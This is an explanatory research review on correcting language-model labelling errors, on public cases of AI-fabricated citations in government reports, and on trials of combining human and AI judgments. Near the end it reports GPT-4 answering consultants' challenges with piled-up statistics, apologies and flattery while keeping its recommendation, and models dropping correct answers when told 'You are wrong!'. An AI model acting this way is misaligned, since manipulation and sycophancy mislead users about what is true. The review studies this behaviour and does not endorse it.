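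The variance of the estimate is the variance of the human-minus-model differences divided by 500 (about 0.000193) plus the variance of the model's labels divided by 19,500 (about 0.000012). Its square root, the standard error, is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of 2.8 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 36% | ±0.7 points |
| 500 human labels alone | 29% | ±4.0 points |
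| Corrected estimate | 30% | ±2.8 points |

The model's labels alone give the narrowest margin of error but the wrong estimate. The correction makes the 500 human labels about as informative as 1,000 would be on their own. To compare the two sides, the researcher would correct each side's share separately. In the second row of the earlier table, this would lower the government's share and raise the rebels' by about 10 points each, which would remove the false difference.

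### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning uses the same idea but corrects the label of every text before the regression. It first predicts what a human would say about each text, using the model's label and other information such as the outlet or date. For texts that people have labelled, it then adds a correction:

corrected label = predicted human label + (human label − predicted human label) / chance of selection

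If the researcher selects 500 of 20,000 reports at random, each has a 1 in 40 chance of selection. When the prediction for a selected report is 0.8 and the human label is 0, the corrected label is 0.8 − 40 × 0.8, or −31.2. This value makes no sense for a single report, but the large correction stands in for about 40 reports that nobody checked, and it makes the average of the corrected labels right. If the prediction is the model's own label and every text has the same chance of selection, this average is practically the same as the estimate from prediction-powered inference.

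The method allows some reports to have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the researcher knows each report's chance. A researcher could therefore check a larger share of the reports that mention both sides, if these seem harder to label.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on four datasets with labels from four models. On average, both methods gave regression results closer to those from a fully hand-labelled dataset than using the available human labels alone did. Design-based supervised learning was usually more accurate, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than human labels alone at every sample size. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 human labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026)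 explains in a tutorial that software for both is available.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The researcher must choose which reports to label by hand at random, or at least give every report a known, nonzero chance of being chosen. If the researcher checks only short, clear reports, the model will seem more accurate than it is and the correction will be too small. The hand labels must also be separate from any data used to train the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) found that using the same data for training and correction made the margins of error too narrow. Choosing the prompt whose results best match the 500 hand labels, and then using those same labels for the correction, would probably cause a milder version of this problem.

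The human labels must be reliable too, because the correction moves the estimate towards them. If the people who label the reports overstate violations by five points, the corrected estimate will also be five points too high. These people should also work without seeing the model's labels, since people often accept wrong suggestions.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, propose a two-stage correction for use with less reliable human labellers. Ordinary labellers check a random sample, and experts review a random part of it. The experts' decisions correct the ordinary labels, which then correct the model's. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, the typical error was 10% to 17% lower than with the expert-reviewed labels alone. The method still assumes that the experts are right.

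### What the correction costs in precision

The corrected estimate always has a wider margin of error than the model's labels suggest, and its margin can even be wider than that from human labels alone. If the model in the example disagreed with people on 25% of the reports, with equal numbers of misses and false alarms, the margin would be 4.4 points, compared with 4.0 from human labels alone. Later versions of prediction-powered inference avoid this by multiplying the model's labels by a weight, λ. The method uses only human labels when λ = 0 and is the original formula when λ = 1. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and that a suitable choice makes it at least as precise as human labels alone. Under the rule in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), λ would be about 0.72 in the original example,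 which would narrow the margin from 2.8 to 2.5 points.

Baumann and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off. When they mixed human and model labels without a correction, they found a false difference for 30% to 38% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. One method, which corrects the estimate and selects texts on which the model is likely to be wrong, reduced this to about 5% with only 100 human labels. But the corrections also increased the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels was the most accurate approach on average, with an overall error rate of about 20%.

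That 20% comes from labels the study treats as perfect. The samples missed some differences that the full datasets could detect because they were smaller. The study's headline claim that 100 human labels beat 100,000 model labels applies only to false positives. A small sample shows few differences of any kind, and even random labels produced false ones only 8% of the time.

It is unclear why the corrections did worse than human labels alone here but better in Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Baumann and colleagues counted significant results, while the other team measured the distance from the full-data estimate. Card also finds the result puzzling and quotes another study in which design-based supervised learning usually needed 800 to 1,000 human labels before it helped.

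*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts, but precision depends mainly on the number of hand labels, not their share. In the example, with 500 hand labels and the original formula, the margin would still be 2.7 points even if the model labelled a million more reports.

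## Case reports and self-reports from policy work

Most of what we know about model errors in policy work comes from cases that became public. A researcher who uses a model to label data can hand-check a random sample to estimate how often it errs, but nobody seems to have done this for government reports. In the four main cases here, official documents cited works that do not exist. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote two of these documents and admitted using AI for some citations. The other two came from the US government, and the evidence that AI was used in them comes from the citations themselves.

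### A welfare review in Australia

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework and check whether the IT system behind it followed the law and official policy. The framework is the system for reducing or stopping payments to welfare recipients who do not meet requirements such as looking for work. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025 as part of a A$440,000 contract.

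On 22 August, Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded Deloitte a journalist's list of errors and asked for an answer the same day (Rishniw, 2025, *Urgent response requested*). The list included citations to two nonexistent books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, a nonexistent article by Carolyn Adams, and a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, Deloitte had cited Carney's article to support a point about modular software, but the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

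Five days later the journalist found a more serious error. Emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025) show that Deloitte had quoted a federal judge, whose name it misspelt, on the evidence needed to establish a welfare debt. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and the case number it gave belonged to an unrelated migration case.

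Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance in a letter that, after finishing the review, its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool that ran on older OpenAI models. They used the tools to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format a source list and draft citations.

This explanation is plausible but does not fully account for the page numbers in the footnotes. The footnotes cited one of the nonexistent books several times, with different page numbers each time, such as 47–9 and 122–5, which nobody could have taken from the book. Either the draft citations were so incomplete that the tools made up most of them, or AI was used for more than the letter describes.

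The errors passed at least two checks. Deloitte's staff had training in responsible AI use and reviewed the output, but they caught only some of the mistakes. Three days before delivery, a department official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues", nine of which were broken links in footnotes. Most of these links contained a stray space, but three led to missing pages. A missing page can mean that the cited source doesn't exist, but the official didn't ask whether the sources were real.

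An outside reader quickly noticed the errors. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, told the Associated Press (2025) that he had never heard of one of Crawford's supposed books and that its title sounded preposterous. He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media. The Associated Press dates the report's publication to July, but the department gives 14 August in its *Secretary statement on progress under the Targeted Compliance Framework Integrity Assurance program*. By the department's date, the journalist's enquiry came eight days after publication and seven weeks after delivery.

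### Correcting the Australian report

The documents the department released include a check of each footnote in the final report and in a shorter statement that Deloitte wrote alongside it. In what appears to be the table for the shorter document, 13 of 45 entries needed review. Five of those entries cited works that the checker could not find or that did not exist. The others had smaller faults, such as a Senate report credited to the wrong committee and two authors whose first names were swapped.

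Even this check missed errors. It accepted a 2018 article by Carney as published in the *Monash University Law Review* in one table and in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum* in the other. It flagged the wrong report number for an Ombudsman's investigation in two footnotes but accepted it in a third. The checker may have confirmed that a work existed without comparing every detail.

Deloitte replaced some of the missing sources with real ones. For the nonexistent Adams article on "lessons from the social security system", it suggested her article on the structure of the Australian Information Commissioner's office. In *Deloitte AI Scandal*, Karp (2025) reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors and that two academics questioned whether the references to their work were relevant. The department replaced the report again in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted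 Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the contract price. Rishniw had asked for the repayment partly because Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI use. She also disputed Deloitte's statement that it had told the department what caused the errors. The department had agreed to AI analysis of computer code, but she wrote that nobody had told it AI had caused the false citations.

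Deloitte changed no findings or recommendations, and the department kept working on the recommendations. That may be reasonable, because the review also drew on interviews, internal documents and the code. But Rudge considered the invented quotation worse than the invented books because it misstated the law in what was effectively an audit of legal compliance.

### A health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

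In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan from Deloitte for staffing its health service over ten years. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million. Six months later, the local news outlet The Independent reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* (2025) that the plan contained at least four citations to works that do not exist or appear not to.

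Some of the false citations named real researchers. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes one that listed Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, as a co-author. She said the paper does not exist and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

Another false citation was more closely tied to a decision. According to CTV News, Deloitte cited a nonexistent article on the costs and benefits of recruiting health workers inside the province instead of overseas. If the plan relied on that citation for its comparison, the error affected the analysis as well as the footnotes. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it had used AI "selectively" to support a small number of citations and had not used it to write the plan. It stood by the recommendations but did not say in its statement what other evidence supported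 the comparison.

Global News reported in *Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations* that the province asked Deloitte to check its own work. No outside body seems to have examined whether the report's recommendations still hold. Ricochet and The Independent later reported that the province's accounting watchdog would not investigate because much of Deloitte's consulting business falls outside its oversight.

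### Two US health documents

In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that some of the studies it cited did not exist. The Washington Post found that some web addresses in the report contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its sources.

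The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT, but it doesn't show who used it or for which parts of the report. The White House spoke of "formatting issues", much as the Australian official had. The government corrected citations and said the substance was unchanged.

The other case reached a court. On 23 June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Grantees would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. The notices cited seven articles in this part of the text. Two local governments and two non-profit organisations sued, and their lawyer Kate Talmor looked up the articles. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) quotes her results:

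- Two articles appeared to be completely made up.
- Three were not in the journals cited, but their titles resembled those of articles in other journals.
- She did not report the other two as missing.

The similar articles did not necessarily support the text either. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) gives the example of a study of sexually transmitted infections in adults with multiple partners, which HHS had apparently cited when discussing adolescents' sexual decisions.

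The judge, Christopher Cooper, called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not determine how the errors got into the notices. On 19 August, in his *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, he barred HHS from carrying out the new policy while the case continues.

The false citations probably had little effect on the outcome. They take up a few lines of a 61-page opinion, in which Cooper also found that the new rules were probably too vague, conflicted with the evidence and broke with earlier policy without explanation. HHS itself had noted a "near absence" of standards for teaching body literacy, so the requirement would have looked weak anyway. The ruling is preliminary and does not restore the grants HHS had already cancelled.

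### Comparing the cases

| Document | Evidence of AI use | Who found the errors | Time after publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | Deloitte confirmed that AI tools caused citation errors | A university researcher, then a journalist | 8 days | Partial refund, same recommendations |
| Newfoundland and Labrador health plan | Deloitte admitted using AI for some citations | A local news outlet | 6 months | Promised corrections, same recommendations |
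| "Make America Healthy Again" report | Inferred from false citations and a ChatGPT marker | A news site | 1 week | Corrected citations, same conclusions |
| US teenage pregnancy grants | Inferred from false citations | A lawyer suing the government | At most 8 weeks | Policy blocked for now, mainly for other reasons |

Press reports describe similar problems elsewhere. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases that embarrassed governments, apparently including South Africa's draft AI policy. Moon (2026) writes in *A report on the benefits of AI* that an investigation found many hallucinations in a KPMG paper on that subject.

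Outsiders publicly exposed the errors in all four cases in the table, and each had an advantage over the officials who had read the documents earlier. Rudge knew Crawford's field, journalists could ask the supposed authors, and Talmor was trying to win a lawsuit. We can't conclude from these cases that outsiders catch most errors, because there is no news story when an official deletes a nonexistent book from a draft. Deloitte's staff removed some of the Australian errors before publication, and nobody knows how many reports had all their errors removed in the same way.

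The cases also suggest that false references often support claims that writers had already decided to make. According to Deloitte, the Australian errors entered after the analysis was finished, and the firm later looked for sources to replace the missing ones. HHS had used the term "body literacy" in a policy notice a year before it cited the seven articles. The recruitment article in the Canadian plan may be an exception, because a study of costs and benefits could have shaped the conclusion.

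When a conclusion stays the same after a false source is removed, it may have had plenty of other support, or its authors may never have based it on evidence. In the first case the false citation is an embarrassment, but in the second, correcting it hides a weakness that readers ought to know about. Most of the people who judged that the conclusions were unaffected had written the reports themselves. A better test would be to give outside specialists the report without the false sources and ask which recommendations they would still make.

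### Errors that never become cases

Public cases can't show how common errors are, because nobody knows how many reports contain errors that readers missed. They also overrepresent the kinds of error that readers find most often. Suppose 1,000 government reports each contain one fabricated reference and one wrong estimate. If readers find 5% of the references and 0.5% of the estimates, newspapers could write about 50 fabricated references and five wrong estimates. Fabricated references would look ten times as common as wrong estimates, although the two are equally common.

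The real difference in detection could be larger. Anyone can search a publisher's catalogue for a book, whereas checking an estimate may require data that only the government has. In the Australian review, the department let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the welfare system's computer code. There is no sign that this analysis was wrong, but a mistake in it could have mattered more than a mistake in any footnote, and Rudge could not have found it by reading the reference list.

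Published reports also have more readers than most policy work. The ministry analyst's two-page briefing on the ceasefire would go to the minister and perhaps a few colleagues, so no professor would come across the nonexistent article and no journalist could ask its supposed authors about it. Who appears in the cases also depends on whose reports people check. Deloitte wrote two of the four documents, but journalists had good reason to look at its other reports after the Australian story broke in August 2025.

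### What people say about checking

Surveys can reach people whose errors never became public. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, conducted between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% said sometimes and 11% said never.

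People who check only some answers often choose them by how much is at stake. One said they were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if they knew too little to judge it themselves, or if it seemed illogical. Others mentioned only the last of these reasons, and one checked only when an answer seemed wrong or unclear. Checking only such answers would miss plausible errors. Rudge found the title preposterous, but it had not troubled Deloitte's staff or the department, who did not know Crawford's work as well.

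People can also be wrong about how many errors they have encountered. About two-thirds (68%) said they had experienced hallucinations, and another 14% did not know whether they had. Of those who had, 58% described poor content as the main way they recognised them. Such recollections would leave out errors in well-written, sensible answers, just as the newspaper cases leave out wrong estimates.

Ryser and colleagues also cite two larger surveys from 2025 that seem to show much less checking than their own. In one, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% of employees had relied on a model's output without verifying it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on AI too much. In the other, by the consulting firm EY, fewer than a third of AI users regularly verified its output. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because 62% of users in Ryser and colleagues' survey did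 not always check. That is close to KPMG's 66% if KPMG counted everyone who had ever skipped a check.

None of these surveys focuses on policy analysts or forecasters, and surveys that ask those groups how they check model output are hard to find. Ryser and colleagues recruited people through their university, LinkedIn and email, and about a quarter were students. They consider the results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds, but a sample of volunteers can't establish that. Analysts might check more than these respondents because a mistake can damage their reputation, or less because they have tight deadlines.

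### How far to trust these answers

Some participants said that they always verified a model's output, but also that they accepted its summaries uncritically, perhaps because they didn't think of a summary as something to check. "Verify" could also mean anything from a quick web search to reading the original study. The percentages don't show how often a check found an error.

The survey may have changed participants' answers by showing them an example of a hallucination. Two participants seem to have lost trust in language models after seeing it. Someone who has just read about a model's mistakes may also be reluctant to admit that they never check for them.

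Deloitte's letters show that formal statements about checking can be unreliable too. On 2 September 2025, the firm wrote that its staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors. Six weeks later, in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both statements can be true if the staff's review was inadequate, but someone who read only the September letter would have thought better of the process. Between the two letters, Deloitte completed what it called a comprehensive independent review of the documents, but the report still needed more corrections in 2026.

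Admissions of not checking are more believable than claims of checking, because few people gain by making themselves look careless. Some of the 38% who say they always check may not, so the 62% who say they do not always check is better read as a minimum. Behaviour in experiments such as Shaw and Nave's also suggests this, though their puzzles had no sources to look up and little depended on the result.

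Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing people's self-reports with their chat logs. For policy work, a researcher could choose ten footnotes at random from an analyst's latest briefing, ask how the analyst checked each one, and look at the analyst's browser history to see whether they opened the source.

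## Trials of ways to combine human and model judgments

An organisation can't easily tell how carefully its analysts check a language model's output, but it can control when they see the output. It can show an analyst the model's answer from the start, ask for the analyst's own answer first, combine separate answers from the analyst and the model by a fixed rule, or use the model's answer alone.

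### People, AI systems and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. People with AI clearly did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

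Combining people with an AI improved on the people alone where they were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues found both outcomes in an experiment with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

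Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone on tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). They seemed to do better than that baseline on tasks where people created text or images (g = 0.19), though chance could explain the gain. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are little help in judging methods that combine separate answers by rule. The baseline is also slightly too strict, because researchers identify the better of the two from the results, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate.

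*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that these experiments mostly used image classifiers and similar programs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments on generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The shortfall was estimated from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this comparison was exploratory.

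AI agents extracted the figures, so their errors could have entered the results. A model from another company checked the figures from 30 papers and found no mistakes. Even if that model missed nothing, almost one in ten of all the papers could still contain mistakes.

The older experiments may also underestimate what people can learn to do with AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis had conditions in which people were told the right answers as they went along. Combinations tended to do better in those conditions, which fits the earlier finding that pay and feedback made people more selective about a chatbot's answers. But none of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them may explain the better results.

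### Deciding before seeing the advice

Decide-first is one of several designs called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the meals. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to answer first and could then revise, had to click to see the advice, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

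In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to see AI advice before deciding, to decide before seeing it, or to work without AI. For each of 12 classroom situations, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, and an answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. GPT-4 drafted the advice, and Yan edited it so that half was misleading.

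In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US doctors a customised GPT-4 and up to six cases based on real patients, without planting any errors. One group could use the model from the start, and the other first answered using ordinary resources such as web search.

| Task and advice | Without AI | Advice first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meals, wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
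| Meals, all advice | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Teaching, misleading advice | – | 37% | 54% |
| Teaching, good advice | – | 66% | 65% |
| Diagnosis, unedited advice | 75% | 85% | 82% |

The decide-first figures for meals combine all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly. People with these designs caught more of the AI's errors than people who saw the advice immediately, but were no more accurate overall. On meals where the AI was right, their accuracy, calculated from the averages, was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. They seem to have rejected more good advice too.

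In the teaching experiment, having participants decide before seeing the advice ("decide-first") raised accuracy by 16 points when the advice was misleading and lowered it by one point when the advice was good. On those figures, decide-first improves overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice is misleading. Adjusting for participants' earlier scores puts the loss under good advice nearer four points, which raises that threshold to about 20%. The loss could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real one. Even when they decided first, participants changed 10% of their answers from right to wrong after seeing misleading advice.

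The doctors who got advice first did slightly better, although the three-point difference could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored nine points higher (p = 0.026). The model alone averaged 87%, so the doctors had more to gain from following its advice than the trainee teachers, who were given misleading advice half the time.

The decide-first doctors also got a less independent second opinion. They pasted their own answers into the chat with the case, although the model had instructions to analyse the case before considering them. In a sample of these chats, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not seen them. This is another reason to record the first answer outside the chat.

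Results with other designs are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, but participants thought "what if" questions helped more. In Ming's pilot, people who used a model to check an earlier guess forecast badly, though they had not been assigned to work that way.

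### What decide-first costs

Doctors took 688 seconds per case when they decided before seeing the advice and 631 when they saw the advice first, a difference that could be due to chance. After Everett and colleagues excluded six doctors who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%. An analyst with one afternoon could spend that extra time on the two or three numbers that matter most in a briefing, but perhaps not on every fact.

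In both groups, at least 95% of the doctors said they had enjoyed using the tool and would use it in their daily work, though people who volunteer for a study of AI probably like it more than most.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most protective designs least, but the average ratings support this trade-off only weakly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use the system often (3.62, compared with 3.78). The main evidence is a correlation across participants, in which those who trusted or liked the system less did better when the AI was wrong. Some of them may have disliked it because they had noticed its errors.

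The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% with the forcing designs. Among other people, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

### Averaging two forecasts

Averaging human and model forecasts fixes the weight of each in advance, whereas a person who decides first still chooses how much weight to give the model. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) compared averaging with letting a model weigh the human forecast. GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast, but a plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. The models evidently did not make the best use of the human forecast, though newer models may weigh it better.

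Simple algebra shows when averaging helps. For probabilities, the Brier score of the average is the mean of the two forecasters' Brier scores minus a quarter of their mean squared disagreement. Suppose an analyst scores 0.20 and a model 0.16:

- If they typically disagree by 30 points, the average scores 0.18 − 0.09/4 = 0.1575, slightly better than the model alone.
- If they typically disagree by 20 points, it scores 0.18 − 0.04/4 = 0.17, worse than the model alone.

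The average of two forecasters' predictions beats the better forecaster only if the gap between their scores is less than half the mean squared disagreement. When one forecaster is much better, disagreement mostly reflects the other's mistakes. This seems to have happened when Csaszar and colleagues combined an investor's ranking with Gemini's.

Unequal weights can score better than equal ones. The best weight on the model is 0.5 plus the analyst's Brier score minus the model's, divided by twice the mean squared disagreement between their forecasts. In the first case this weight is 0.72, and the combined score improves to 0.153. In the second it is 1, so the best combination is the model's forecast alone. To calculate these weights, an organisation needs a record of past forecasts that the analyst made without seeing the model's.

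Averaging human and model estimates reduces errors but does not identify them. An equally weighted average still contains half of the model's error, and averaging cannot be used on errors that are not numerical, such as fabricated citations.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

For yes-or-no questions, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a rule that brings in another person only when needed:

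1. One person and the model answer separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the model are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the model is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
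- The first person is wrong, the model is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The total is 0.826, so the tree is right about 83% of the time, while a majority of three people would be right 78% of the time. The first person and the model agree on 62% of questions, so the tree uses an average of 1.38 people per question, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that calls the third person only to break a tie.

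The calculation changes when people and the model share errors. Suppose that on 20% of questions the model and every person give the same wrong answer, and that on the rest the model is always right and each person is right 87.5% of the time. The people are still right 70% of the time and the model 80%, but the tree no longer catches any of the model's errors. Whenever the model is wrong, the first person agrees with it, so nobody calls the second. People call the second person only when the model is right, and that person sometimes overrules it.

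| Arrangement | Right | Model's errors that pass | Errors added by people | People per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| Tree, independent errors | 82.6% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 1.38 |
| Tree, shared errors | 78.75% | 20% | 1.25% | 1.10 |

Real cases probably fall between the two versions of the tree. In *Beyond AI advice*, which tested the same procedure, the second person often sided with the AI when it was wrong. The rule also depends on people not consulting the model on their own. If the first person privately copies the model on half of the questions in the independent example, the share of questions on which the person and the model give the same wrong answer rises from 6% to 13%. An organisation that saw only how often they agreed might take the higher rate as a sign of reliability.

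### Results on geopolitical forecasts

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets by combining answers that people and machines had already given, so nobody actually worked this way. Two of the datasets contained geopolitical forecasts:

| Dataset | Questions | People | Machine | Gain over a majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | 111 | Statistical model of past data | 10.4 points |
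| ForecastBench | 422 | 500 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

In the first dataset, the tree also used 28% fewer human answers. But the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, so the gain over the majority came from adding a better forecaster. The people were online recruits, not professional analysts. The ForecastBench entry came from a version of the test that gave Claude the current market price on market questions, so part of the machine's advantage may have come from other people's forecasts.

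The tree also discards information, because it turns every probability into a yes or a no. With a threshold of 50%, the analyst's 15% and the model's 35% both count as predictions that the ceasefire will hold. Because they agree, the second analyst never sees the question, and the twenty-point difference has no effect. If the ministry counted any model forecast above 30% as a warning, the same two forecasts would conflict and the second analyst would decide. A lower threshold catches more breakdowns but produces more false alarms, so the minister has to decide whether a missed breakdown or a false alarm is worse.

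### The case for leaving the person out

Involving a person can make the result worse if the model is more accurate than the person. On yes-or-no questions, a person who can overrule a model improves its accuracy only if more than half of the changes are right. In the example with independent errors, the person and the model disagree on 38% of questions, and the model is right on 63% of those. If the model were right 95% of the time, it would be right in 89% of disagreements. A person who overruled it at every disagreement would make the results much less accurate, and one who never overruled it would add cost without changing the accuracy.

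The trials mostly support this argument. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations were less accurate than the AI alone when the AI was better than the humans. The tree was less accurate than the machine in every dataset. Doctors with a customised GPT-4 did not do better than the model alone in either arrangement, though chance could explain the difference. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another trial in which doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks and took longer than doctors without it, but did no better than GPT-4 alone.

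One reply is that somebody has to answer for the decision. Berger and colleagues argue that law, professional rules and public trust often require a human decision-maker, and the tree ensures that at least one person has independently reached the final answer. Accountability is a reason to accept some loss of accuracy, but it is not evidence that no accuracy is lost. It is also a weaker reason when the person merely signs what the model wrote, because an analyst who copied the 35% cannot explain it when the minister asks. A named official could still be responsible for choosing the model, monitoring its record and deciding when to stop using it, without judging every case.

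A better reason to expect people to improve accuracy is that they may have information the model lacks. The ministry analyst, for example, may have read a confidential cable about a commander's plans. Most of these trials can't test this, because they give people and the model the same material. In the diagnosis trial, everyone worked from a written case, whereas doctors normally have to question and examine the patient first. If the ministry can safely give the cable to the model, the analyst's advantage may disappear. Otherwise, the ministry could let analysts overrule the model only when they name the information it lacked, and later count how often they were right.

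People may also do better on unusual cases, even if the model does better on average. Everett and colleagues cite earlier radiology research in which machines did well at large-scale image analysis, but people were still better at ambiguous cases that required context or experience. A ceasefire with an unprecedented guarantor might be such a case. But almost any conflict looks unusual to someone who knows it well, so analysts could mark the exceptional cases before they see the model's forecast. If they are more accurate than the model on those cases, the ministry should let them decide those and leave the rest to the model.

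## Tests of methods for checking facts and sources

An analyst can look for errors in a model's answer by asking the same model again, asking other models, hearing two sides argue, opening the source or checking the references with software. These methods are listed from most to least dependent on the model that made the claim.

### Asking the same model again

The quickest check is to challenge an answer in the same chat. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied logs of 4,339 prompts from 72 management consultants who did this while using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that when consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first added statistics to support it. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them but kept the recommendation. It answered further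 questions with a wider mix of arguments.

Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in. The 72 also seem to be only those who challenged the model, since *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the whole group at 244. On his website, Stephen Downes objects that the GPT-4 in the study dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. If it has none, a model that defends its recommendation isn't necessarily wrong.

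Tests on questions with known answers often find the opposite problem, that models give up correct answers too easily. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" or, separately, "You are wrong!"

| Model | "Are you sure?": wrong answers corrected | "Are you sure?": right answers abandoned | "You are wrong!": wrong answers corrected | "You are wrong!": right answers abandoned |
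|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 of 31 | 2 of 169 | 11 of 31 | 14 of 169 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 67 | 72 of 133 | 11 of 67 | 30 of 133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 69 | 9 of 131 | 11 of 69 | 93 of 131 |
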